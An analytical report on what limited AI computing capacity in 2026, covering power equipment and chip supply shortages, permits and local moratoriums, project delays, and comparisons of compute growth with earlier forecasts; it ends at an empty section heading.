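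Buying transformers early costs little compared with leaving a data centre idle. Wood Mackenzie priced a small American-made transformer, rated at 20 megavolt-amperes, at $1.28 million before tariffs. Six would cost $7.7 million and roughly supply a 100-megawatt site. Paying for them in full 26 weeks early, at 8% interest, would add about $0.3 million. At the same rate, the interest on a hypothetical $1 billion building that stood idle for 24 weeks would be about $37 million.

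Ordering early works for one developer but not for all of them. If everyone orders six months earlier, factories still make the same number of transformers, and the queue gets six months longer.

### Gas turbines

Gas turbines drive the generators in gas-fired power plants. They matter to data centres that produce their own power and to utilities that need new plants to supply data centres. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi are the main manufacturers.

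Quoted waits for large turbines range from about three years to six. EUCI reports about three years for Siemens Energy, and Mitsubishi Power told S&P Global that delivery takes five (*Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*, 2026). Wood Mackenzie's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* gives six years. In July, GE Vernova was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026). Utility Dive reports that small turbines take 18 to 36 months.

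A rough calculation suggests that the average wait is shorter than six years. GE Vernova's backlog of 116 gigawatts, Siemens Energy's 60 and Mitsubishi's 32 add up to 208 gigawatts. Wood Mackenzie puts the world's manufacturing capacity at 60 to 70 gigawatts a year, so the three backlogs equal a little over three years of output. Some buyers may be reserving slots for later dates, or the manufacturers may not yet have reached full capacity.

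New orders reached 110 gigawatts at the end of 2025, well above that capacity, so the backlog should keep growing for now. GE Vernova is raising its output from about 50 large turbines a year to between 70 and 80, and Mitsubishi plans to double its capacity through 2028. The main obstacle is the supply of blades for the hottest part of the turbine. Manufacturers grow each blade as a single metal crystal, and only a few suppliers can do this at scale. Wood Mackenzie also mentions labour shortages and trade costs.

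Higher turbine prices won't deter many AI developers. Wood Mackenzie expects turbines to cost $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, almost three times the 2019 price. That adds about $400 million per gigawatt, which is a lot for a utility but a modest part of the cost of a gigawatt of AI servers.

### Memory, packaging and chipmaking machines

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A new memory factory takes three to five years to build, but the manufacturers have responded faster by moving production away from ordinary memory. According to TechSpot, this has raised the prices of components for PCs and game consoles. The shift gives AI companies more memory, but it can't continue indefinitely without new factories.

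Capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's main packaging method for AI chips, was "extremely tight" in July 2026 (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). It was still short in September, when Nvidia and Apple were taking most of TSMC's packaging and advanced chip production (Chen 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). TSMC may also raise packaging prices by 20% (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*).

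The packaging shortage should ease faster than the others. In *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, Chen (2026) reports that packaging machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive. The monthly output in that title is market rumour, but the short lead time makes a large increase in 2027 plausible. Outside packaging firms are also expanding, and Intel offers a competing method.

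The logic dies themselves take longer. Many AI chips need TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and the company is adding factories that use it. According to Wallstreetcn's transcript of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, one in Taiwan should start production in the first half of 2027, the company's second Arizona factory in the third quarter of that year, and others in Taiwan and Japan in 2028. TSMC is also converting machines from an older process, which adds some capacity sooner.

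Each new chip factory needs machines that few companies can make. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC's finance chief said that equipment supply was tight and that the company was planning well ahead with suppliers. A factory also takes time to start production after its machines arrive. TSMC was already installing machines in Arizona in October 2026, about nine months or more before production is due.

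Trade policy has affected these inputs less than electrical equipment, because the American chip duty exempts data centres and China has paused its metals ban. Western export controls on chipmaking machines reduce the output of Chinese factories but not of TSMC. The shortages come mainly from demand growing faster than companies can build factories.

### Ways around the queue

Developers with enough money can get power sooner in several ways. One is to order equipment before a project has a customer. Chevron ordered seven large turbines from GE Vernova about two years before it signed a contract to supply Microsoft, according to Global Data Center Hub. A developer that orders early risks owning expensive equipment it can't use, and the risk is higher for a custom transformer than for a turbine that another buyer would readily take.

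Many developers now plan to generate power on site. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reports that projects relying wholly or partly on their own power make up fewer than 10% of announced facilities but nearly half of announced capacity. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, rented mobile gas generators for its Memphis data centre because the wait for grid power was too long. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* cites an IEA estimate that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power could be supplying data centres worldwide. But many of these projects need turbines, so they have to wait for those instead of a grid connection unless they can use small or rented machines.

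Batteries can carry a site through hours when the grid is short of power, but they don't generate any. They also need converters to connect to the grid, and Yao and Dvorkin expect shortages of those too. Wood Mackenzie estimates that the tariffs of August 2025 raised the cost of a battery project by roughly 14%, more than for any other type of project it examined.

EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026) reported in November that developers and power suppliers were turning to second-hand turbines. The supply of these is limited, and moving one to a new site adds to the world's generating capacity only if it would otherwise have stood idle. New transformer suppliers could help more, if Tarver is right about the spare capacity, but utilities have to check that unfamiliar equipment meets their technical and security standards.

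In *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026), Dvorkin says that utilities have to outbid data centre developers for equipment and that the extra cost ends up on electricity bills. The largest AI companies can therefore reduce their own delays considerably without shortening the average wait.

### Which shortage binds in late 2026?

Shortages of memory, packaging or advanced chip production limit how many AI chips exist, while shortages of transformers, switchgear or turbines mostly determine where and when those chips are switched on.

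The best evidence that chips are the tighter limit comes from TSMC. In July, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the shortage of advanced capacity was far larger than outsiders imagined, according to TechNews' *魏哲家解析 AI 市況，先進製程產能缺口龐大，未來數年迎接極佳營運前景* (2026). In October, Wei told investors that TSMC had sent teams to check construction and power supply at American data centres, and that the results were good. TSMC also raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth to about 44% and added another factory to its plans. It has an interest in sounding confident, but it would also lose a lot of money if it built factories for chips that customers couldn't install or power.

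CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* argues that electricity matters more, because large cloud companies can't power all the chips they already own. That was true of Microsoft in late 2025 and may still be true of some companies. But a shortage at some companies doesn't show that power limits the world total, because others may have data centre space with power but no chips to put in it.

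Chip supply is more likely than power to be the main limit on the world's AI computing in late 2026, but at many American sites the main limit is power equipment. Shortages of advanced chip production and memory look likely to last longer than the shortage of chip packaging, because easing them depends on new factories.

This limits how much a late transformer can slow AI overall. If a quarter of the world's AI capacity comes online 24 weeks late and compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the world has about 9% less compute running at any given moment, equivalent to a delay of 1.2 months. The loss is smaller if the owners can move some of the chips to sites that already have power. If the forecast already allowed for slow transformers, only the wait beyond that allowance counts.

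Power could become the main limit by about 2028. TSMC's new factories should be producing by then, while a large turbine ordered today from GE Vernova wouldn't arrive until 2031. The new American transformer plants will help, but they open only in 2027 and 2028. If turbine and transformer factories can't expand as fast as chip factories, growth would slow, and the delay would lengthen each year.

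So far, the shortages seem to have kept growth from exceeding the IEA's projections more than they have pushed it below them. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) keeps the central projection of data centre electricity demand in 2030 close to the one made in 2025, despite the investment boom, because of bottlenecks in energy and technology supply. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* adds that demand could exceed earlier projections after 2030, partly because today's investment will ease those bottlenecks.

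## How much time do permits, grid connections and local opposition add?

Approvals probably delay new AI computing capacity by only about a month overall, and most of that delay already existed in 2025. A zoning dispute or a missing grid connection can hold up a single data centre for years, but the overall delay is smaller because approvals overlap with other work and a developer that one county rejects can often build in another.

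### What a large American data centre needs

A data centre first needs zoning approval from the city or county, usually after public hearings, and construction can't start without it. Approval may take a few weeks if the land is already zoned for industry, but a contested rezoning can take more than a year.

The site also needs an air permit for its backup generators and any gas plant it runs. Under the Clean Air Act, regulators have up to a year to decide on a complete application from a major source of pollution. Many data centres avoid being classed as a major source by agreeing to limit the hours their generators run, which gets them a quicker minor-source permit.

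Federal environmental review applies only if a project uses federal land or money, or needs certain federal permits. The law sets a deadline of one year for a short review and two years for a full one, though agencies can extend both. Many private sites used to need a federal permit to fill streams or wetlands, but a 2023 Supreme Court ruling removed much of that land from federal protection. A POLITICO analysis of permit records from January 2024 to June 2026 found at least 26 data centres with streamlined water permits and dozens more with none (Willson, 2026, *The ‘time-consuming’ permits dozens of data centers are skipping*). The developers of one Stargate site in Texas withdrew their application after concluding that they no longer needed a permit.

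The grid connection often takes longest. The utility studies whether its lines can carry the extra load, then builds whatever is missing, such as a substation. Dominion Energy, which serves most of Northern Virginia, said in 2024 that its largest new customers might wait up to seven years.

| Approval | Rough time | Can construction go on meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | Weeks to more than a year | No |
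| Minor air permit | A few months | Depends on the state |
| Major air permit | About a year | Only in part |
| Federal environmental review, if needed | One to two years | Usually not |
| Grid study and connection | One to seven years | Yes |

Apart from the legal deadlines, these are rules of thumb, and they vary a lot between states.

Because these waits overlap, it is hard to say how much time any one approval adds. Suppose a hypothetical site needs 9 months for zoning, then 24 months for construction, and 36 months for a grid connection requested on the first day. It would open after 36 months. Instant zoning alone would save no time and an instant grid connection alone would save 3 months, but removing both waits would save 12. A developer that avoids the grid queue by generating its own power may therefore find that zoning or the air permit now limits how soon it can open.

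### Build times, and what Colossus skipped

Epoch AI's figure of two years for a gigawatt-scale site is typical, but some sites are much faster or slower. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt. The hub covered 13 large American sites, which together held about 15% of the world's AI compute.

Epoch AI starts counting build time when satellite images or local permits show land clearing or construction. It estimates a site's power from the cooling equipment visible in the images and compares the result with permits and company statements. By default it assumes a building begins operating 150 days after the roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment isn't there yet. The power estimate based on cooling could be wrong by a factor of two, although it was nearly exact in the two cases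 where Epoch AI knew the true figure. Some of the build times were forecasts, because in November 2025 Epoch AI still expected several of the sites to reach a gigawatt during 2026.

The two years start with land clearing, so they leave out most of the time spent on zoning but include any wait for power after construction ends.

xAI's first Colossus data centre, in Memphis, is the usual example of a fast build. The company says it took 122 days in 2024. xAI moved into an empty appliance factory, so it didn't have to put up a building. With batteries and its rented gas turbines, it could start before the larger grid connection was ready. It also ran turbines without an air permit, relying on an exemption for temporary equipment that environmental groups said didn't apply. The county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, about a year after the site had started up.

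The 122 days aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's two years, because the first Colossus opened with 100,000 H100s, which need roughly 150 megawatts. A better comparison is Colossus 2, which xAI projected would reach a gigawatt in 12 months, the shortest time in Epoch AI's data. So a developer with plenty of money and a high tolerance for legal risk might save about a year on a site of that size. Few others can copy the whole approach, since empty factories near good power lines are rare and there are now long waits for turbines.

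### Cancelled projects and moved projects

Local opposition now stops many data center projects. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts at least $260 billion of American cancellations in the first nine months of the year, half of that in the third quarter. The true total is probably higher, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. About half of the projects that met local opposition this year were cancelled.

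Relae counted 16 projects stopped in the third quarter, worth $64 billion, compared with Heatmap's $130 billion, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). Local governments formally refused seven of the 16, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew the other five. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* uses a broader category, projects blocked or delayed, and counts 75 in the first quarter, worth about $130 billion. That count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

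Heatmap's $260 billion is hard to convert into computing power because the announced sums may or may not include servers. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre costs about $30 billion per gigawatt with servers, and roughly a third of that without them. The $260 billion would be about 9 gigawatts if it includes servers and about 27 gigawatts if it doesn't. Either figure is well above the 2025 total. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* reports that the 25 projects cancelled that year in Heatmap's data amounted to at least 4.7 gigawatts.

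Much of this capacity isn't lost, however. Developers often propose more sites than they intend to build, and a developer that loses a vote can apply in the next county. These totals count outcomes at each site and don't track whether the developer later built the same capacity elsewhere. By Heatmap's figures, the largest technology companies still expect to spend more than $800 billion this year, which suggests that they are finding sites for most of it. Some projects also go ahead after losing a vote. Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026) reports that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre and construction began weeks later.

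A project that moves to another site still loses time. If a developer spends nine months on a rezoning that fails and only then looks for other land, the replacement opens at least nine months late. The delay may be very short if the developer was already preparing a second site.

### State and local pauses

In July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a statewide moratorium, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a stop to state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. Hochul expects the pause to last about a year, but it has no fixed end date, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The order doesn't apply to local permits or to projects whose applications were already complete. MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* lists the exemptions, which include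 research facilities.

Data centres totalling nearly 12 gigawatts were waiting to connect to New York's grid in May, according to Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center*. That is an upper limit on the capacity affected by the state's moratorium, because the order exempts some of those projects, and developers would never have built others even without it. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that a stricter bill was on its way to the governor in early December.

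Texas matters more for frontier AI because it has far more large projects, including Stargate's Abilene site. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott stopped new data centres from connecting to the main Texas grid until its operator, ERCOT, had audited them. On 21 September he extended the pause to state environmental permits. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) describes both orders. The research firm BNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data-centre load and cost projects up to $15 billion, according to Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*.

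Most of that capacity wasn't about to open. Developers planned to complete only 16 gigawatts in 2026, according to *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026). The order also left many projects unaffected, according to *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (KERA News, 2026), and ERCOT had already planned to audit some of the others. *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026) reports that regulators were reviewing environmental permits again by 18 November. ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December, according to *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* (DCD).

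Suppose the Texas pause delays a tenth of the world's new AI capacity by four months, which is probably an overestimate. If total AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the world would have 2.6% less of it than without the pause, equivalent to a delay of about ten days.

Other states have stopped short of this. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban, according to Data Center Watch. Virginia legislators proposed moratoriums in October, according to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers* (2026). Washington's governor favours tighter rules, while environmental justice groups there want construction paused (Sundberg, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*, 2026).

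Local pauses have spread much faster. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that most states had at least one by August, and that most of the pauses were temporary, to give officials time to write standards. *Colorado Lawmakers to Renew Data Center Fight in 2027 Session* (Focal News, 2026) counts at least 18 Colorado municipalities with one. DCD reported that the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, voted in September to pause new applications.

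Slowing AI is mostly, but not entirely, a side effect of the pauses. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, attributes them to worries about the environment and quality of life, combined with a wider backlash against AI. Bernard also found that only 11% of new data centre bills offered incentives to developers, down from about 32% in an earlier set. AI safety advocates disagree about whether to support moratoria.

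### Attempts to speed up approvals

The federal government is trying to speed up data centre projects, even as states and counties slow them down. A July 2025 executive order directed agencies to expedite permits for large data centres. In May 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed letting developers lay foundations and wiring before they have a major air permit (Waters, 2026, *EPA Data Center Permits Raise Local Concerns*). The proposal could save a site several months, but only if the air permit is what holds it up.

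An EPA proposal from July would let states drop the 30-day public comment period for some minor permits. It drew more than 4,200 comments and wasn't final in early October (Jones, 2026, *Data Center Permits Draw EPA Rule Pushback*). EPA guidance, also from July, has already taken effect and exempts power plants with no connection to the public grid from one federal air programme (Jones, 2026, *Data Center Permits Face EPA Oversight Shift*).

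The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) is the main actor on grid connections. In December 2025 it ordered PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, to write clear rules for data centres beside power plants. The order also created a "non-firm" service, described in Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers*. Under this kind of service, the operator can cut a customer's supply when the grid is strained, so the customer may be able to connect before the utility finishes its upgrades. In June 2026 FERC told six regional operators to reform or defend their rules for large users, with replies due by 17 August, according to Linklaters' *FERC Orders Data Center Integration Reforms*. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) explains that FERC chose separate orders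 over one national set of terms partly to limit lawsuits.

There is little evidence so far that these reforms have worked. The grid orders are too recent to have changed the opening dates of sites that take two years to build. The wetlands ruling has the clearest effect, because developers have skipped a step that lawyers describe as slow, but POLITICO's analysis counts permits and does not measure how many months developers saved.

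### The delay from approvals alone

A forecast by the research firm Sightline Climate helps estimate the total delay. Hiar reports that in February 2026 the firm expected 30% to 50% of the data centres due that year to slip to 2027 or later, compared with 26% that missed their date in 2025. Up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction, according to Axios.

Sightline attributes delays to power limits, local opposition and equipment shortages without separating their effects, so the share due to approvals is a guess. The table assumes that late projects are a year late on average and that compute grows 2.5-fold a year. The last column counts only delay above the 2025 level, because recent trends already include the rest.

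| Case | Capacity that is late | Part due to approvals | Total delay to compute | Delay beyond the 2025 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | A quarter | 0.6 months | 0.1 months |
| Middle | 40% | Half | 1.7 months | 0.6 months |
| High | 50% | Three quarters | 3.3 months | 1.5 months |

These figures count every late building as lost compute, which overstates the delay while chips are scarcer than powered buildings. If half of the affected chips went to other sites, the middle case would fall to 0.8 months in total and 0.3 months beyond the 2025 level. A reasonable estimate is therefore about one month in total, of which one to two weeks is new, but anything from almost nothing to three months is plausible.

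The estimate could be too low for later years. Most of the projects that communities stopped in 2026 would have opened in 2028 or later, so Sightline's figures for 2026 don't include them. If the share of late projects keeps rising every year, approvals will slow the growth of capacity instead of reducing it by a fixed amount.

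## Has computing capacity fallen behind forecasts?

Computing capacity has mostly kept up with forecasts. Many data centres are opening later than their developers announced, but the supply of AI compute is growing about as fast as it has since 2024 and is roughly in line with a prominent forecast from 2025. Tariffs, late power equipment and slow approvals have probably delayed that supply by about a month, though the evidence fits anything from no delay to three months.

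### Schedules, trends and forecasts

People who say AI infrastructure is "behind" may be comparing it with a company schedule (the opening date a developer announces), the past trend (the growth rate of recent years, extended forwards) or a dated forecast (a published prediction with a figure and a year).

Computing capacity can fall behind developers' promises while keeping up with its past trend and exceeding a forecast. Suppose developers opened 10 gigawatts last year, promised 30 this year and opened 20. A third of the promised capacity is late, yet new capacity has doubled. That is on trend if it also doubled in earlier years, and a forecast of 15 gigawatts for this year would have been too low.

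### Are data centres opening late?

In the best-known estimate of delays, Sightline Climate forecast that 30% to 50% of the data center capacity due in 2026 would not open that year. *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) describes the sample as 777 projects worldwide, each above 50 megawatts and announced since 2024. Developers planned to open at least 16 gigawatts across about 140 of these projects in 2026, but only about 5 gigawatts was under construction in February.

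Sightline Climate based its range mainly on 2025, when 26% of expected capacity was delayed and another 10% of projects moved their opening dates. The range doesn't follow directly from the construction count, since almost 70% of the capacity would open late if developers really hadn't started on the other 11 gigawatts.

Sightline had counted only nine cancellations when its analyst Olivia Wang spoke to Latitude Media (2026), although news reports often changed "late" to "late or cancelled". Wang also said delays were worst among smaller and newer developers.

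Sightline's estimate is compatible with fast growth, because the 16 gigawatts was nearly triple what developers had built in 2025. If half of it is late, developers will still add about 1.5 times as much capacity as in 2025, and if 30% is late, they will add twice as much. Newer chips also do more computing per watt. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tripled its power capacity in 2025 but roughly quadrupled its computing power, which implies a gain of about a third in computing per watt. With that gain, developers would add between 1.9 and 2.7 times as much computing power as in 2025.

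SynMax, which analyses satellite images, reached a similar figure by a different method. It looks for milestones such as cleared land and foundations, then checks them against permits, company statements and interviews. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that about 40% of American AI data centres due in 2026 were at risk of delay, with major projects likely to miss their dates by more than three months. The article doesn't give the number of sites in the sample.

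One of SynMax's examples is a 1.4-gigawatt campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which Oracle is developing for OpenAI. It was due in the second half of 2026. In early April, images showed six cleared plots for ten planned buildings, with work under way on only one. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year, but considered 2027 more realistic. It also found only one building under construction at a 1.2-gigawatt site in Milam County, Texas.

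OpenAI said its buildout was "on schedule", and Oracle and SB Energy, the developer in Milam County, made similar statements. They may have meant private contract dates rather than public ones. Independent data support SynMax on Shackelford, though. Epoch AI recorded no computing capacity there in April and expected the first capacity on 1 January 2027.

If 40% of new capacity arrives three months late and compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the world has about 8% less compute than scheduled, equivalent to an overall delay of 1.1 months. This estimate would be too low if the typical delay is well over three months, and too high if sites outside the United States have shorter or fewer delays.

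### The case against the 50% figure

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centres, thinks the reports of widespread delay are badly wrong. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, argue that Sightline's sample leans towards large, speculative announcements from inexperienced developers. By their count, two of the biggest technology companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. They also say that most of the capacity Sightline flagged was never going to open in 2026, and that SemiAnalysis had already forecast that such projects would open in 2028 or later.

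Chip sales also suggest that Sightline's sample is incomplete. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the AI chips sold up to early 2026 would draw more than 10 gigawatts, and a data centre needs roughly twice the power of its chips. If half of those chips were sold in 2025, they needed about 10 gigawatts of data centre capacity, but Sightline's figures imply that developers built only about 5.5 gigawatts that year. The gap is large, even though some chips went into older buildings or were still waiting for a site.

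SemiAnalysis cites the stability of its forecasts as evidence for its view. In the six months to June 2026, its estimate of year-end North American capacity changed by about 1% for sites that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for rented space. These small changes show that the firm saw few surprises, but not that the buildings opened on time. SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest in presenting rival data as unreliable.

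Knuhtsen and colleagues accept that some delays are real. The cloud company Nebius and its developer planned to have 100 megawatts running in New Jersey by the end of 2025, but satellite images from mid-December showed enough cooling for only about 25 megawatts. Late equipment accounted for two months of the delay, and installation inside the finished shell took much longer than planned. The first 50-megawatt building took 10 or 11 months instead of four, which is still fast for the industry. Oracle's New Mexico campus is a more serious case. In June Oracle promised delivery in the first half of 2027, while SemiAnalysis expected 2029.

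The two firms disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both think that newcomers' projects are delayed most and that many announcements are speculative. Sightline's figure indicates reasonably well whether announced projects will meet their dates, but it is a poor guide to how much computing capacity the world will have.

### What happened later in 2026

Evidence from the second half of the year points to rapid building, although late projects can't be fully counted until the year ends. American spending on data centre construction, excluding servers, rose 73% in a year, according to Downing (2026) in *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*. Finished space was also filling up, with vacancy in the main markets tracked by the property firm CBRE falling to 1.4% in the first half of 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *CBRE*).

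Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel wrote in *Datacenters 2027* (October 2026) that many giant sites were on time, including Stargate's in Abilene and Amazon's in Indiana. They forecast that the world would add more than 50 gigawatts of data centres in 2027, while the investor Brad Gerstner had recently guessed about 25. Gerstner's figure looks low, because SemiAnalysis counts over 24 gigawatts at just 40 campuses where construction is well advanced.

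The forecast of 50 gigawatts may be too high, however. Epoch AI puts the cost of a gigawatt at roughly $10 billion without servers, so the Census Bureau's figure of $85 billion a year would pay for only 8.5 gigawatts in the United States. Reaching 50 worldwide would require spending to keep climbing steeply, unless the Census Bureau's figure leaves out much of the electrical and cooling equipment.

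### Did growth slow in 2026?

Epoch AI's published doubling times seem to show a sudden slowdown. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports growth of 3.3 times a year, while *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, October 2026) reports 2.5 times. Both figures are for the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter.

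The two fits differ mainly in when they start. Emberson's starts in 2022, so it includes 2023, when growth reached roughly sixfold as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The newer fit starts in 2024. If sales grow sixfold in one year and 2.5-fold in each of the next two, they grow 37.5-fold in total, or about 3.3-fold a year on average. Sales could therefore have grown at a steady 2.5-fold a year since the start of 2024 and still produced both results. The clear slowdown in the data came around the end of 2023, before the 2025 tariffs and the 2026 moratoriums.

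Changes in coverage may have widened the gap. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the data go back to 2022 for Nvidia but only to 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers. If the older fit used unadjusted totals, adding companies to the data would have looked like growth. The older estimate was also imprecise, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 times a year, according to a short summary of it, *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026).

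Epoch AI found some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they were not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with either a mild slowdown or steady growth. The data cover at most 11 quarters, and for most of the underlying sales estimates, the high end of the range is about twice the low end.

Chip generations make the pattern harder to read. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has risen 49% a year since 2023, but unevenly. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If the compute sold grows 2.5-fold a year and the compute per dollar grows 1.49-fold, spending grows about 1.7-fold. In a period without better chips, compute sold would therefore grow at an annual rate of only about 1.7-fold, even if spending rose as fast as before. Part of 2026 may have been such a period, because Nvidia had recorded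 no sales of Rubin, its next generation, by the end of its July quarter.

Other recent figures don't suggest a slump. New compute grew 2.7-fold in 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold over the past year, and that shipments of Google's AI chips through the supplier Broadcom had doubled in a single quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

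All these sales figures count chips that suppliers have delivered, whether or not anyone has switched them on. If chips sat in a warehouse waiting for a transformer, the trend would not change until their owner ordered fewer.

Data on individual sites help to fill this gap. The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. On that trend, the largest site in early November 2026 would have had about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that the actual largest, xAI's Colossus 2, had 1.5 million.

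Plans for later sites fall short of the trend. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, but the trend would require about 5.2 million by then. That would be three to four months behind the trend, unless another company builds a larger site by then.

### What forecasters expected

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that a training run with about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 would probably be feasible by 2030. That would mean training compute kept growing about fourfold a year. It also judged that a single campus could have 1 to 5 gigawatts of power by then. The largest sites are already close to a gigawatt, so they look likely to reach the bottom of that range years early.

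Training compute also seems to be on track. Epoch AI's latest estimate is that it has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 4.1-fold a year since 2010. But a fit that starts in 2020 would barely change if growth slowed for one year, so it is weak evidence about 2026. Companies could also fall short of the 2024 study's projections by choice, because it estimated what would be possible.

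The compute forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025, is easier to check. It predicted that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, from about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. At that rate, the total would reach 18 million at the end of 2025 and 41 million at the end of 2026.

Epoch AI estimated the stock at about 20 million at the end of 2025. It had tripled that year, so buyers received about 13 million in 2025. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, buyers will receive about 33 million more, bringing the total to about 53 million, almost four months ahead of the forecast. But if chips take one quarter to start running, about 42 million will be in use at the end of 2026, almost exactly as forecast. With a lag of two quarters, the figure is about 33 million, or three months behind. The sales estimates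 are too uncertain to show more than that capacity is roughly in line with the forecast.

### Will longer lead times slow growth?

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth in compute would soon slow, even if investors stayed interested. The returns on AI are uncertain, so investors won't commit a trillion dollars at once. They will pay for a larger system, see how much money it makes, and then decide on the next one. Each round takes longer than the last, because larger systems require slower kinds of construction.

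| Main constraint | One developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
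| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

From these figures, Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had over $15 billion of compute in 2025, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. If lead times lengthen as estimated, it would reach that level around 2035.

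The five-year delay comes from growth that keeps slowing, rather than a one-time drop in level, so it accumulates even though $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases. On the old trend, each 2.2-fold step takes one year. The time per step now rises by about a year for each tenfold increase. A 2.2-fold step is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so each step takes about four months longer than the one before. The steps last roughly 1.2, 1.5, 1.9, 2.2 and 2.5 years, and with a final part-step the total is about ten years instead of five.

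The result depends heavily on how much time each tenfold increase adds. Epoch AI thought the effect could be half as large, although in that passage it gave the central figure as eight months instead of a year. The same calculation puts the trillion-dollar system in about 2034 if each increase adds eight months, and in about 2032 if it adds four. The article also lists ways to avoid the delay, such as developers seeking permits before they have funding or a government paying for a crash programme.

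So far, growth has been faster than this argument implied. By November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. These rates partly reflect earlier years, so they could hide a recent slowdown. But Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The 2025 article also forecast Meta's Hyperion site for late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects very large capacity there by January 2028, though the two dates may refer to different stages of the site.

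The part of the argument about chip factories may still prove right. Its thresholds apply to a single developer, but all the large developers depend on the same few factories, so the industry reaches the limit sooner. The chip shortage of 2026 is consistent with this.

### How much of the shortfall is due to frictions?

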